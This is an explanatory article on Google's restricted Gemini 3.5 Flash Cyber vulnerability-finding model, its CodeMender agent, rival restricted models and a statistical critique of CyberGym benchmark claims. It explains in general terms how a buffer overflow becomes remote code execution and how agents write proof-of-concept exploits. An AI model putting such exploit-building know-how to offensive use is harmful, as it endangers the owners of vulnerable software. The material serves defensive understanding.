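# Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber: Google's restricted model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

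## What Google announced in July 2026

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a language model that Google trained to find, confirm and repair security flaws in software. Google announced it on 21 July 2026 and restricted it to governments and trusted partners because attackers could also use it to find flaws. It is a small model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the fast, cheap models that Google sells to the public. Several news outlets called it a rival to Mythos, a line of restricted models from the AI company Anthropic that are strong at hacking. Google released a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, on 2 September 2026.

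### A flaw found, proved and fixed

Suppose a photo-printing shop's website lets customers upload pictures with captions. The site's program reserves memory for a 64-character caption. Each picture file includes the length of its caption, but the programmer forgot to check that number. If the listed length is 500, the program copies 500 characters into a space made for 64, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something it should not. Most customers will never trigger it because their captions are short, and the shop could run the program for ten years without noticing anything wrong.

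Suppose a thief discovers that the address of the next instruction the computer will carry out lies next to the caption. The thief makes a picture file whose extra characters overwrite that address and send the computer to the thief's own instructions. That file is an exploit, a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Security engineers call the result remote code execution, because the thief now runs code on someone else's machine, and they count it among the worst things a flaw can allow.

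The repair is a line or two of code that rejects any file whose stated length is greater than 64. A code change that removes a vulnerability is called a patch. To test this one, the shop's programmer uploads the thief's file to check that the patched program rejects it, then uploads ordinary pictures to make sure the site still works.

An honest engineer who suspected the flaw would have good reason to build the same file as the thief. The shop's programmers could spend an afternoon arguing over a suspicion, but a file that takes over a test machine proves the flaw is real. The skill of finding and proving flaws is therefore dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, and it is hard to see how anyone could teach a model to do one without the other.

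Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many software flaws went unnoticed for years because only a few experts could find and exploit them. The shortage of experts gave some protection, but recent AI models have sharply cut the cost, effort and expertise needed.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples to improve it at one kind of task. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. An agent given the photo shop's code might read it, notice the unchecked length, make a test picture, run the program on it and read the crash report. It might then adjust the picture and try again, write the patch and repeat the test. Google's agent for this work is CodeMender, and outsiders were to have access to Flash Cyber only through it.

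### Three models, one of them restricted

Google announced Flash Cyber alongside two general-purpose models in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeds 3.5 Flash for coding, office work and tasks involving images. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Companies measure language model use in tokens, which are fragments of text, often short words or parts of words. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 and $2.50 for the same amounts and produces about 350 tokens a second. Developers and anyone with the Gemini app could use both models on the day of the announcement.

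Google gave no specific date for Flash Cyber, saying only that governments and partners would be able to use it "soon" through a limited-access pilot that would expand over time. Google's engineers were already running the model on the code of Chrome, Android and other products.

Google also opened CodeMender, its agent for scanning code and proposing patches, to business customers on the same Tuesday. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter* (2026) reports that the agent entered preview with Salesforce and Robinhood among its early testers. Business customers got CodeMender with Google's generally available models, not with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google had fine-tuned for this work.

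Google also released 3.6 Flash, a public model, with stronger safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. At the same time, it was preparing to give selected defenders a restricted model that was better at finding and exploiting flaws.

Raluca Ada Popa, who leads security for Gemini at Google DeepMind, and Four Flynn, the lab's vice president of security and privacy, describe Flash Cyber more fully in a separate post, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026). They start from the concern that AI agents now find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. OpenAI had raised much the same concern a month earlier in *Daybreak* (2026), writing that patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck and that open-source maintainers faced thousands of reports, many of them false alarms. This helps explain why Google presented Flash Cyber as a model that validates and patches flaws as well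 as finding them, since a tool that only produced more reports would add to the backlog.

Popa and Flynn name several defensive jobs for the model, including scanning a large codebase, which is all the source code behind a product. A patient person could check every code path, or route through the instructions, in the photo shop's program, but a web browser has far too many. Popa and Flynn argue that a single expensive call to a very large model can become a bottleneck, whereas an agent can call a small model repeatedly and check many more paths.

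Another job is scanning commits, which are recorded changes to a codebase. A company that checks each commit as it comes in can catch the photo shop's mistake on the day somebody writes it, before any customer uploads a picture. Large software companies make changes all day, so the price of each check determines whether they can afford to check every commit or only a sample. Speed matters more in reviews before a product launch, when the team has a fixed date and a late scan is useless. Popa and Flynn also mention frequent rescans of code that a company has already checked.

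These jobs all involve a high volume of work, and Google's case for a small model depends on that. Using one makes economic sense only if many cheap passes over the code find roughly what a more expensive pass would have found.

### Who came first

By July Google was joining a field that Anthropic and OpenAI had already entered.

- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain critical software, under the name Project Glasswing.
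- On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 as an upgrade for the same restricted group. The public got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker one.
- On 22 June OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. An earlier preview had mainly been less inclined to refuse security work; OpenAI described the June version as more capable too.
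- On 21 July, fifteen weeks after Mythos Preview, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered their strongest security models only to defenders they had chosen. Google took a small model and trained it further for security. Anthropic, by contrast, attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber keeps the general abilities of GPT-5.5.

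Google and Anthropic were partners as well as competitors, though the press would soon describe Google as Anthropic's challenger. Google was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and had signed up to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to defend its own software. Anthropic also listed Google's cloud platform among the places where participants could use the model.

### "Rival" and "alternative"

Mythos was the obvious comparison for a journalist in July, and it was already famous well outside the security industry. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), a report for Fortune, reminded readers that Anthropic had first thought the model too dangerous to release.

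*Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web within hours of the launch, made the comparison most bluntly, describing the security model as "aimed straight at Anthropic". Quartz made the same comparison in its headline, and its article, *Google is launching three new AI models* (Tolomia, 2026), cited CNBC's view that the release positioned Google to gain ground on Anthropic, the early leader in automated code defence.

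Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* focuses instead on price and does not mention Mythos. It describes Flash Cyber as part of a push to turn DeepMind's research into security products for businesses, and Google as building a range of models for different jobs and budgets rather than relying on a single flagship.

Popa and Flynn call the model a cost-efficient and highly capable alternative to "large, costly cybersecurity models". Neither their text nor the joint post mentions Anthropic's Mythos, though some headlines and summaries could suggest otherwise. The summary in *Google launches a cheaper alternative to large AI security models like Mythos*, a page from the news aggregator AInauten, puts Google's phrase and Anthropic's product in one sentence, so a reader could easily think Google had made the comparison by name.

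"Rival" suggests that a buyer could swap one model for the other and get about the same result, while "alternative" could also describe a weaker model that is useful because it is cheap enough to run constantly. Google went some way towards the stronger claim in the joint post, which describes competitive performance at the frontier. But that phrase referred to results on one public benchmark, CyberGym, with the model working inside CodeMender and several copies of it contributing to one report. Because the claim was about how that whole system performed on one test, "Mythos rival" overstates it considerably.

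"Rival" fits the market. Both companies were offering restricted security models to governments and to firms with critical software, and a security team with a fixed budget might well have to choose. Google's wording on cost is plausible but incomplete. The two launch posts give no price for Flash Cyber and state only that it costs less per token than larger models. The ordinary 3.5 Flash, on which Google built it, cost $9 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Mythos 5. An agent that calls the cheaper model several times loses some of that saving.

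### The missing flagship

Much of the July coverage was about Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had not released. Google sells its Gemini models in tiers, with Flash as the fast, cheap one and Pro as the most capable. When it launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, it said it looked forward to rolling out 3.5 Pro the next month, but it did not release the model in June.

On 16 July Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google worked on its abilities, particularly in coding. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, Bloomberg had spoken to ten current and former employees, who described frustration inside the company. One said Google had changed the training data in late June to improve Gemini's coding, with disappointing results. Google replied that it was testing the model with partners. It repeated this on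 21 July and added that it had begun the first stage of training for Gemini 4.

Many writers therefore paid little attention to the three Flash models when they appeared five days after the Bloomberg report and one day before Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly results. The headline on Constantin's article said that Google had shipped a Mythos rival "but not the one that matters". The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* says that the talk of Gemini 4 "reads like damage control". According to Axios, Alphabet's shares had fallen nearly 6 percent since the previous Thursday, the day of the Bloomberg report.

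The next day Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued on the earnings call that Google had not fallen behind (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, Reuters). The day after that, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) attributed the late releases partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind, citing half a dozen current and former employees.

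The delay of 3.5 Pro suggests a reason for Google's choice of approach, though Google has not given it as one. If Anthropic is right that Mythos's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding, Google could not expect to get the same ability the same way while its best general model was held up over coding. It could fine-tune a model it had already finished, and have an agent call it many times, without waiting for 3.5 Pro. The delay is not evidence about whether Flash Cyber can find vulnerabilities.

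Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September without waiting for 3.5 Pro. The next day, Shao (2026) noted in the Fortune article *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the flagship had still not appeared. Google has since released the Gemini 4 family, which consists of Carbon, Argon and the cheaper Hydrogen. The software developer Simon Willison has compared the three on his blog.

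## How the model works inside CodeMender

CodeMender is nine months older than Flash Cyber and began mainly as a repair tool. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced it on 6 October 2025 in *Introducing CodeMender*. They reported that in six months of development it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects of up to 4.5 million lines. At the time, the agent ran on Gemini Deep Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

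Google surrounded the model with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and checks. CodeMender's tools included a debugger, a code browser and a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see which ones crash it. Separate agents handled some parts of the job. One compared the patched code with the original to check for anything the patch had broken.

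Customers can change the harness's model with one setting. Google's manuals describe the version for business customers, but neither launch post mentions different steps for the governments and partners in the Flash Cyber pilot.

### One repository from scan to patch

The photo-printing shop with the unchecked caption length could run CodeMender on its repository, which holds the website's code and the history of changes to it. An engineer installs a small client program on the shop's machine. The agent's reasoning happens in Google's data centres, while the client reads files, runs commands and sends back the code snippets the agent requests. Google Cloud promises in *Protect codebases at machine speed* that customers never have to upload the whole repository and that Google keeps session data for at most seven days.

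The agent first scans for suspected flaws. By default it scans the code file by file, several at a time, according to Google Cloud's guide to scanning. A faster option covers everything in one session, and another checks only the files that have changed, which suits a company that wants to check every commit. In the shop's repository, the agent should reach the upload code and report that nothing limits the length of a caption, though this flaw is still unconfirmed. The shop can also import suspected flaws from another company's scanner and start from those.

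Next the agent tries to prove that the flaw is real. It builds the program, writes an exploit (here, a picture file with a 500-character caption) and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the harm a program can do. The sandbox belongs to the customer, so the exploit never runs on Google's machines. If the program crashes as predicted, the agent marks the flaw as verified. If time runs out first, the finding stays open. This is the right default because failing to build an exploit in half an hour does not prove that the code is safe.

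Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* describes how the agent tests a candidate patch. The agent applies the patch to a copy of the code, compiles it, runs the development team's own tests, and then reruns the exploit. A language model acting as a judge also checks that the patched program still does what it did before. The developer then sees the changed lines and decides whether to accept them.

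Google's product managers say this last step takes the most time. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* reports an estimate from Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, that finding a vulnerability takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. An agent can shorten development and testing, but a person still has to approve the patch.

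At launch, CodeMender supported C, C++, Go, Java, Python, Ruby, Rust and TypeScript, according to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026). The product page also lists JavaScript, and the November version of Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* also includes C#, Kotlin and PHP. According to the overview, Google publishes no formal evaluations for individual languages, so customers cannot look up whether the agent is as good at Ruby as at C++.

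### Where a person decides

Google says that CodeMender does not push code to production and that a developer must approve every patch before it enters the repository. According to the August version of Google Cloud's set-up guide, *Install and configure the CLI*, the client also asks for confirmation before it runs a command or changes a file. Customers can switch off both prompts for automated pipelines, which leaves a person to decide only whether to commit the patch.

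Similarly, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel described exploits running in an isolated sandbox in July, but according to the August guide, the built-in sandbox was off by default. Unless the customer turned it on, or ran the whole client in a container or virtual machine, the agent's commands ran directly on the host computer. This was a strange default for a tool that writes working exploits. By late November, Google had turned the sandbox on by default.

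### The case for many cheap calls

Each yes-or-no test in a program can double the number of paths through it, so a function with thirty independent tests in a row has more than a billion paths. No model can follow them all. It has to pick the ones that look suspicious, and it may pick different ones if called again on the same code.

This is the basis of Popa and Flynn's case for calling a small model repeatedly. Sub-agents, which each handle part of the job, then combine the results into a single report. Google allowed up to five calls per report in its test on the CyberGym benchmark.

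Elementary probability shows why this could work. Let p be the chance that one call finds a particular flaw. The chance that a call misses it is 1 − p, and if the calls are independent, the chance that k of them all miss it is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one call finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model has a 20% chance of finding the flaw on each call (p = 0.2), the chance that five calls (k = 5) all miss it is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one finds it is 67%. Ten calls would raise that to 89%, so the second five add much less than the first.

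Five calls also cost five times as much as one. At the price of ordinary 3.5 Flash, five answers of a million tokens each would cost $45, excluding input, while one answer of the same length from Mythos 5 would cost $50. The small model is much cheaper only if its answers are shorter or the large model also needs several calls.

### Tries that fail together

The formula assumes that calls are independent, but calls to the same model are not. Suppose a model finds the same one of five flaws on every call and never finds the other four. Its average success rate is also 20%, but five calls find no more than one call does. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

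*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models, including ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash, four times each on 95 real vulnerabilities. A report counted only if it identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 56 of the 95 over four passes in its better set-up. Across all ten models, a single pass found on average 68% of what four passes found. If that average held for Gemini, one pass would find about 38 flaws, or 40% of the set. If each pass then had an independent 40% chance of finding each flaw, four passes would find about 83, compared with the 56 Gemini actually found.

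Part of the shortfall comes from 11 of the 95 flaws, which were too hard for any of the ten models to find in that set-up. The rest comes from repeated passes tending to miss the same flaws, since passes on the same flaw gave the same result more often than independent tries would.

Using different models helps find flaws that a single model repeatedly misses. One pass from each of four different models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the best single model. The difference is small, but five calls to Flash Cyber lack this advantage because they all use the same model.

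The type of code mattered even more. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws and 31% of those in C. The low score in C matters for Google because Chrome and much of Android are written in C and C++. The test was also easier than a real search. The researchers, who work for the AI vulnerability scanner company AISLE, told each model which files to read, and all 95 flaws were ones that AISLE's own system had found.

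Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran a test closer to Google's design in *The History Is the Detector* (2026). They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, and the ten runs together reported 243 distinct ones. On average, five runs covered 86% of these, whereas five independent runs would have covered about 98%. The second run added 32 new suspected flaws and the third added 18.

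A run with GPT-5 mini cost about $161, and a run with the much larger GPT-5.5 cost about $900. Five GPT-5 mini runs therefore cost slightly less than one GPT-5.5 run, and they produced around 208 suspected flaws, compared with 127 from the larger model. Nobody had tested these suspected flaws by running the code, so some may not be real vulnerabilities.

The same experiment showed that repeated calls can't find flaws in code the model never examines. Pillow's developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that old version. IBM's harness selects which parts of the code the model examines, and 16 of the 21 never reached the model. Ten runs found four of the remaining five, while a typical single run found one. CodeMender also limits which files Flash Cyber examines. In August, its default settings skipped folders that usually hold third-party libraries, and its default list of file types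 omitted Rust's, although Google listed Rust as a supported language.

### False alarms add up too

Calling the model repeatedly finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, and one call per function finds each flaw with probability 0.2 and wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions. The first pass yields 10 real flaws and about 100 false alarms. After five independent passes, the totals are about 34 real flaws and 490 false alarms. Developers can then fix more than three times as many real flaws, but they have to pick them out of more than 500 reports.

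When flaws are rare, even a small error rate on sound code produces more false alarms than finds. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model put the average chance of a flaw at 35% when the true rate was 0.5%. The researchers also tested how well a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, could tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. It ranked the vulnerable one higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was still useful for deciding which functions to examine first. Conventional analysis tools chose the candidates, and stronger agents and people checked them, which led to 187 confirmed memory-safety flaws in open-source projects.

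CodeMender therefore depends heavily on its verification step. The formula for repeated tries counts a success whenever any one call is right, a measure called pass@k, as in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). But a correct report among hundreds of wrong ones doesn't help a developer unless there is a way to identify it. An exploit that crashes the program is a better way to do so than asking another model for its opinion. Wu and colleagues put 2,125 reported flaws from 14 software projects through a stage that re-checked them and attempted exploits. This stage rejected 1,099 of the reports, and running the code produced evidence for 644.

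Checking for crashes also misses some vulnerabilities. A picture file that makes a program overrun its memory usually causes an obvious failure, but a flaw that lets one customer read another's files may leave the program running normally. To confirm that kind of flaw, the agent has to work out beforehand what a successful attack would look like.

### Cheap per token, cheap per flaw

Several studies support the idea that small models can do much of this work. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive security work, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of tasks at $0.04 per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% at $1.85, so one attempt costs about as much as 46 with DeepSeek. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of general command-line tasks, a small model trailed a large one by 17.7 percentage points with one attempt and by 8.0 with 32. That study used an automatic checker to recognise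 every correct answer.

A good harness also seems to help weak models most. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, gave models better instructions and a map of how the functions in a program call one another. With these, Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, found 86% more vulnerabilities, weighted by severity, while GPT-5.5 found 2% more. That fits Google's decision to sell a small model and a specialised harness as one package.

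The same study provides the strongest evidence against Google's argument about cost. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on one commercial-grade codebase whose flaws were not yet public. Ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most expensive, at $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's much larger Opus 5 cost $1.34, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.11 and found more than twice as many flaws as Gemini.

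Flash Cyber might do far better, since Google trained it for this work and CodeMender is a different harness. Results from one codebase are also weak evidence. But Google's claim is about price per token, and the results for its own base model show that this can be a poor guide to the cost of finding a flaw. The research supports calling a small model repeatedly with a strong verification step, but it gives much less reason to think that Flash was the cheapest small model to build on.

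### What Google trained it on

Popa and Flynn name two Google collections that helped them select good examples of real flaws. OSV.dev is a database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and Google has more than ten years of its results. Old flaws are useful for teaching the model because the code is available from both before and after the repair.

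Google also wanted to move away from invented exercises, so its models practised with the tools that security professionals use, on tasks that take hours and on projects with millions of lines of code, such as Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Popa and Flynn do not give the number of examples or the training method. They also do not say which flaws they held back for testing, so readers can't tell whether a benchmark made from old open-source vulnerabilities includes flaws the models trained on.

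Specialised training can help a model detect vulnerabilities. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a security-trained model, built by the researchers, with leading general models at labelling functions as vulnerable or safe. The specialised model had the best overall score and used 218 tokens per function, against 3,961 for Anthropic's Sonnet. On C code, four of the six general models caught at least 95% of the flaws, but only by flagging nearly everything. However, De Wachter and colleagues cite work on Linux code in which fine-tuning changed how readily a model flagged code but not how it assessed it. Only a direct comparison with ordinary 3.5 Flash can show whether Flash Cyber's training made it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code or just changed how readily it flags code.

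### What Google left out

Google did not publish Flash Cyber's size or its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page lists limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens for the base model. Flash Cyber may well share those limits, but Google has not confirmed it.

Google Cloud's price list from late November also omits the token price for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, though it includes the successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. The July posts leave out how many calls CodeMender makes in ordinary use, and how the sub-agents settle a disagreement when one call reports a flaw and four do not. Without the price and the number of calls, nobody outside Google and its partners can work out what a scan with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber costs.

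## What the public benchmark CyberGym shows

Google's claim that Flash Cyber can compete with much larger models depends on CyberGym, a public benchmark built from real vulnerabilities that developers have fixed. In July, CyberGym was the only test on which Google compared Flash Cyber with GPT-5.5-Cyber and other leading security models.

### From a description to a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. All of them came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. For each task, the agent gets the project's source code from just before the flaw was patched, a compiled copy of the program and a description of the flaw. Half the projects have more than 387,000 lines of code. The description is typically 24 words long and usually includes the kind of flaw, its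 cause and roughly where it is.

The agent has to produce an input file that crashes the program by triggering that particular flaw. Security researchers call such a file a proof of concept. It's a very mild exploit, because it doesn't have to take over the machine.

One CyberGym task involved a function that reads a certain image format. According to the task description, which named the function, it fails when one part of the file is shorter than five bytes. An agent running on GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, found a sample image in the right format and made a copy with that part cut short. The program didn't crash, so the agent added one byte and tried again, and the program crashed.

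To check an answer, the researchers run the agent's file on the unpatched and patched versions of the program. They compile both with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program with an error report when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if its file crashes the old version and not the new one. This is a good way to grade because no person or model has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. Reproducing vulnerabilities is also hard for people. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

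### How much the description helps

An engineer who scans the photo shop's code before launch has no description of a flaw and doesn't know whether there is one. Of CyberGym's four difficulty levels, level 0 is closest to this situation because the agent gets the code but no description. Companies mostly advertise scores from level 1, which includes the description. Using the same harness at both levels, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0.

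Wang and colleagues also had agents search for unknown flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. GPT-5 found 22 new vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found 7. GPT-5 had earlier reproduced 22% of a sample of known flaws when given descriptions of them. Its results on known and new flaws aren't directly comparable, since many of the 1,748 programs may have had no flaw left that this method could reveal. The researchers argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because the model with the better score also found more new flaws. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models.

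Stronger models depend less on the hint. In Anthropic's own test, a model gets a fully patched open-source program and no clue about where to look. Mythos 5 crashed 80% of about 830 targets. On 32%, it also gained some control over what the program wrote to memory, a step towards taking over the machine.

Google's September post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, calls CyberGym the standard industry benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. That description is generous for level 1, because someone else has already discovered that the fault exists, though the agent still has to find the faulty code, often among more than a thousand files. Level 1 is closer to the CodeMender step that proves a suspected flaw is real than to the scan before it. The agent also doesn't write a patch, though Google presents patching as one of Flash Cyber's main jobs.

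The benchmark is also limited to memory errors in C and C++, because sanitizers can detect those reliably. Google acknowledged the language limit in September and added an internal test covering 20 languages.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Every CyberGym flaw was public by 21 April 2025, so a later model's training data may include information about any of them. The concern is more specific for Flash Cyber because all of CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, which Google also used to help choose the model's training examples. Popa and Flynn don't say which flaws they held back.

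Wang and colleagues looked for this problem in four older models by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but none of the four models showed a statistically significant drop.

That result is reassuring about ordinary training on internet text, but it doesn't cover a model deliberately trained on old OSS-Fuzz flaws. The same comparison is also impossible for any model with a knowledge cutoff after April 2025.

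### The scores in July

Popa and Flynn gave their result in a chart, and The Decoder read the score for Flash Cyber inside CodeMender as 83.2%. The chart showed five systems, all scoring between 83.1% and 85.6%. Google took its competitors' scores from those companies' own reports.

| System | Score | What its developer disclosed about the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version | 85.6% | A "single-model" evaluation; number of attempts not given |
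| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | One attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, with safeguards off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in CodeMender | 83.2% | Up to five calls to the model for one final report |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | Score reported alongside that of Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | Number of attempts not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | Score reported alongside that of Mythos 5 |

These differences are small enough that luck matters. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score, which is a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

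√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score of 83.2% on 1,507 tasks is 0.96 percentage points. The gap between two systems' scores has a larger standard error, about 1.3 or 1.4 points, because both scores can be off.

Mythos 5 leads Flash Cyber by 0.6 points, or about nine tasks. Chance can easily explain that gap, as well as the 0.1-point gap between Flash Cyber and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 2.4-point lead over Flash Cyber is harder to attribute to chance. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

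This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although both systems worked on flaws from the same benchmark. If they mostly fail on the same flaws, chance is less likely to produce a large gap between their scores. For example, if both ran all 1,507 tasks and got different results on only one in ten, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.8 points, and a 2.4-point lead would almost certainly be real. Both companies' results for each task could settle whether the lead is real, but the launch posts contain only the totals.

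### How many tasks Google ran

Anthropic ran all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. Popa and Flynn write only that the benchmark tests agents against "hundreds" of real vulnerabilities, which could mean that Google used a subset. Wang and colleagues offer a random sample of 300 tasks as a cheaper test.

Google's score of 83.2% can't have come from a single run of that 300-task sample, because solving 249 tasks gives 83.0% and solving 250 gives 83.3%. Solving 1,254 of the full 1,507 tasks does give 83.2%. That is consistent with a full run, but another subset or an average over several runs could give the same figure.

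If Google did use a subset, its score is less certain. On 500 tasks, the standard error would be 1.7 points instead of just under one, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing whole systems

Differences in test set-up are probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Each company chose its own set-up for testing its model, and that choice can change a CyberGym score by far more than 2.4 points.

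GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when Wang and colleagues let it reason at length. The harness also affects the score. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that the company's agent scored about 53%, when earlier evaluations had reached at most about 28%. depthfirst credits better tools, infrastructure and organisation of the agent's work. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5 with a reported score of 50%, so at that time a good harness seems to have raised scores about as much as a new model did.

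Google labelled its July score pass@1, meaning the share of tasks solved when only one final answer per task counts. The label is correct for CodeMender as a whole, which submitted one report, but it doesn't show that CodeMender made up to five calls to the model. Anthropic's pass@1 for Mythos 5 means one attempt. The benchmark's official leaderboard is more open about repeated attempts, listing the number of trials beside each entry and counting a task as solved if any trial succeeds.

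Google disclosed the five calls in the text of its post, and testing the whole system is reasonable because that is what CodeMender customers get. But the result doesn't show how good Flash Cyber is by itself, or whether Mythos 5 would have pulled ahead if it had also been given five calls.

### 77.5% or 83.2%?

In September Google published a new CyberGym chart to introduce Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which scored 86.2%. Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and Zeeb's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (2026) both reproduce the figures. The scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber (85.6%) and Mythos 5 (83.8%) were unchanged, but the score for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber fell from 83.2% to 77.5%. The chart was still labelled pass@1.

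Google's September post doesn't explain the drop, and neither do Agentpedia and Zeeb. Most likely, 77.5% is the score with one call per task, which would explain why only Google's own older figure changed and why it went down. Google could also have changed the harness, the set of tasks or the way it graded them.

A single-call score of 77.5% would put Flash Cyber level with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model before June, and 6.3 points behind Mythos 5. On the full set of tasks, that gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The score would be very good for a small, cheap model, but it wouldn't have justified headlines calling Flash Cyber a rival to Mythos.

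It would also provide a direct test of Google's case for calling a small model repeatedly. If each call had an independent 77.5% chance of success, the formula for repeated tries predicts that at least one of five would succeed on 99.9% of tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.775)^5 ≈ 0.999

A single call would fail on about 339 of the 1,507 tasks. If calls failed independently, two would reach 95% and five should leave about one failure. CodeMender's actual score corresponds to about 253 failures, so the extra calls solved only a quarter of the tasks that one call would have missed.

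The most natural explanation is that the calls tend to fail on the same tasks. If Flash Cyber could never solve 17% of the tasks and solved each of the others 93% of the time, one call would score about 77% and five about 83%, almost exactly what Google reported. Real tasks won't divide so neatly, but Simecek and colleagues and the IBM researchers found that repeated runs of small models also tended to fail on the same tasks.

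CodeMender also has to choose which answer to submit. Picking one of the five at random would score 77.5%, no matter how independent the calls were. CodeMender can do better than that, because CyberGym lets the agent run its files on the unpatched program and discard any that don't cause a crash. But the agent can't run them on the patched version, so it may submit a file that crashes the program through a different flaw. Wrong choices like these could explain some of the missing improvement, but probably not most of it, since three or more of five independent calls would be right on 92% of tasks, and a system that could recognise matching answers could go with the majority. CodeMender may also have made fewer than five calls on many tasks, which would leave less room for improvement.

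Running several different agent harnesses seems to help more than running one repeatedly. Wang and colleagues tested four harnesses with GPT-4.1, and each solved roughly the same share of tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Those agents had far more room to improve than Flash Cyber did, so the gain would probably be smaller now.

### A benchmark near its ceiling

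When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best model without extended reasoning solved 17.9% of the tasks. Ten months later Mythos Preview solved 83.1%. By August 2026 several companies were claiming more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, which calls on the industry to stop using level 1 as its main measure of ability.

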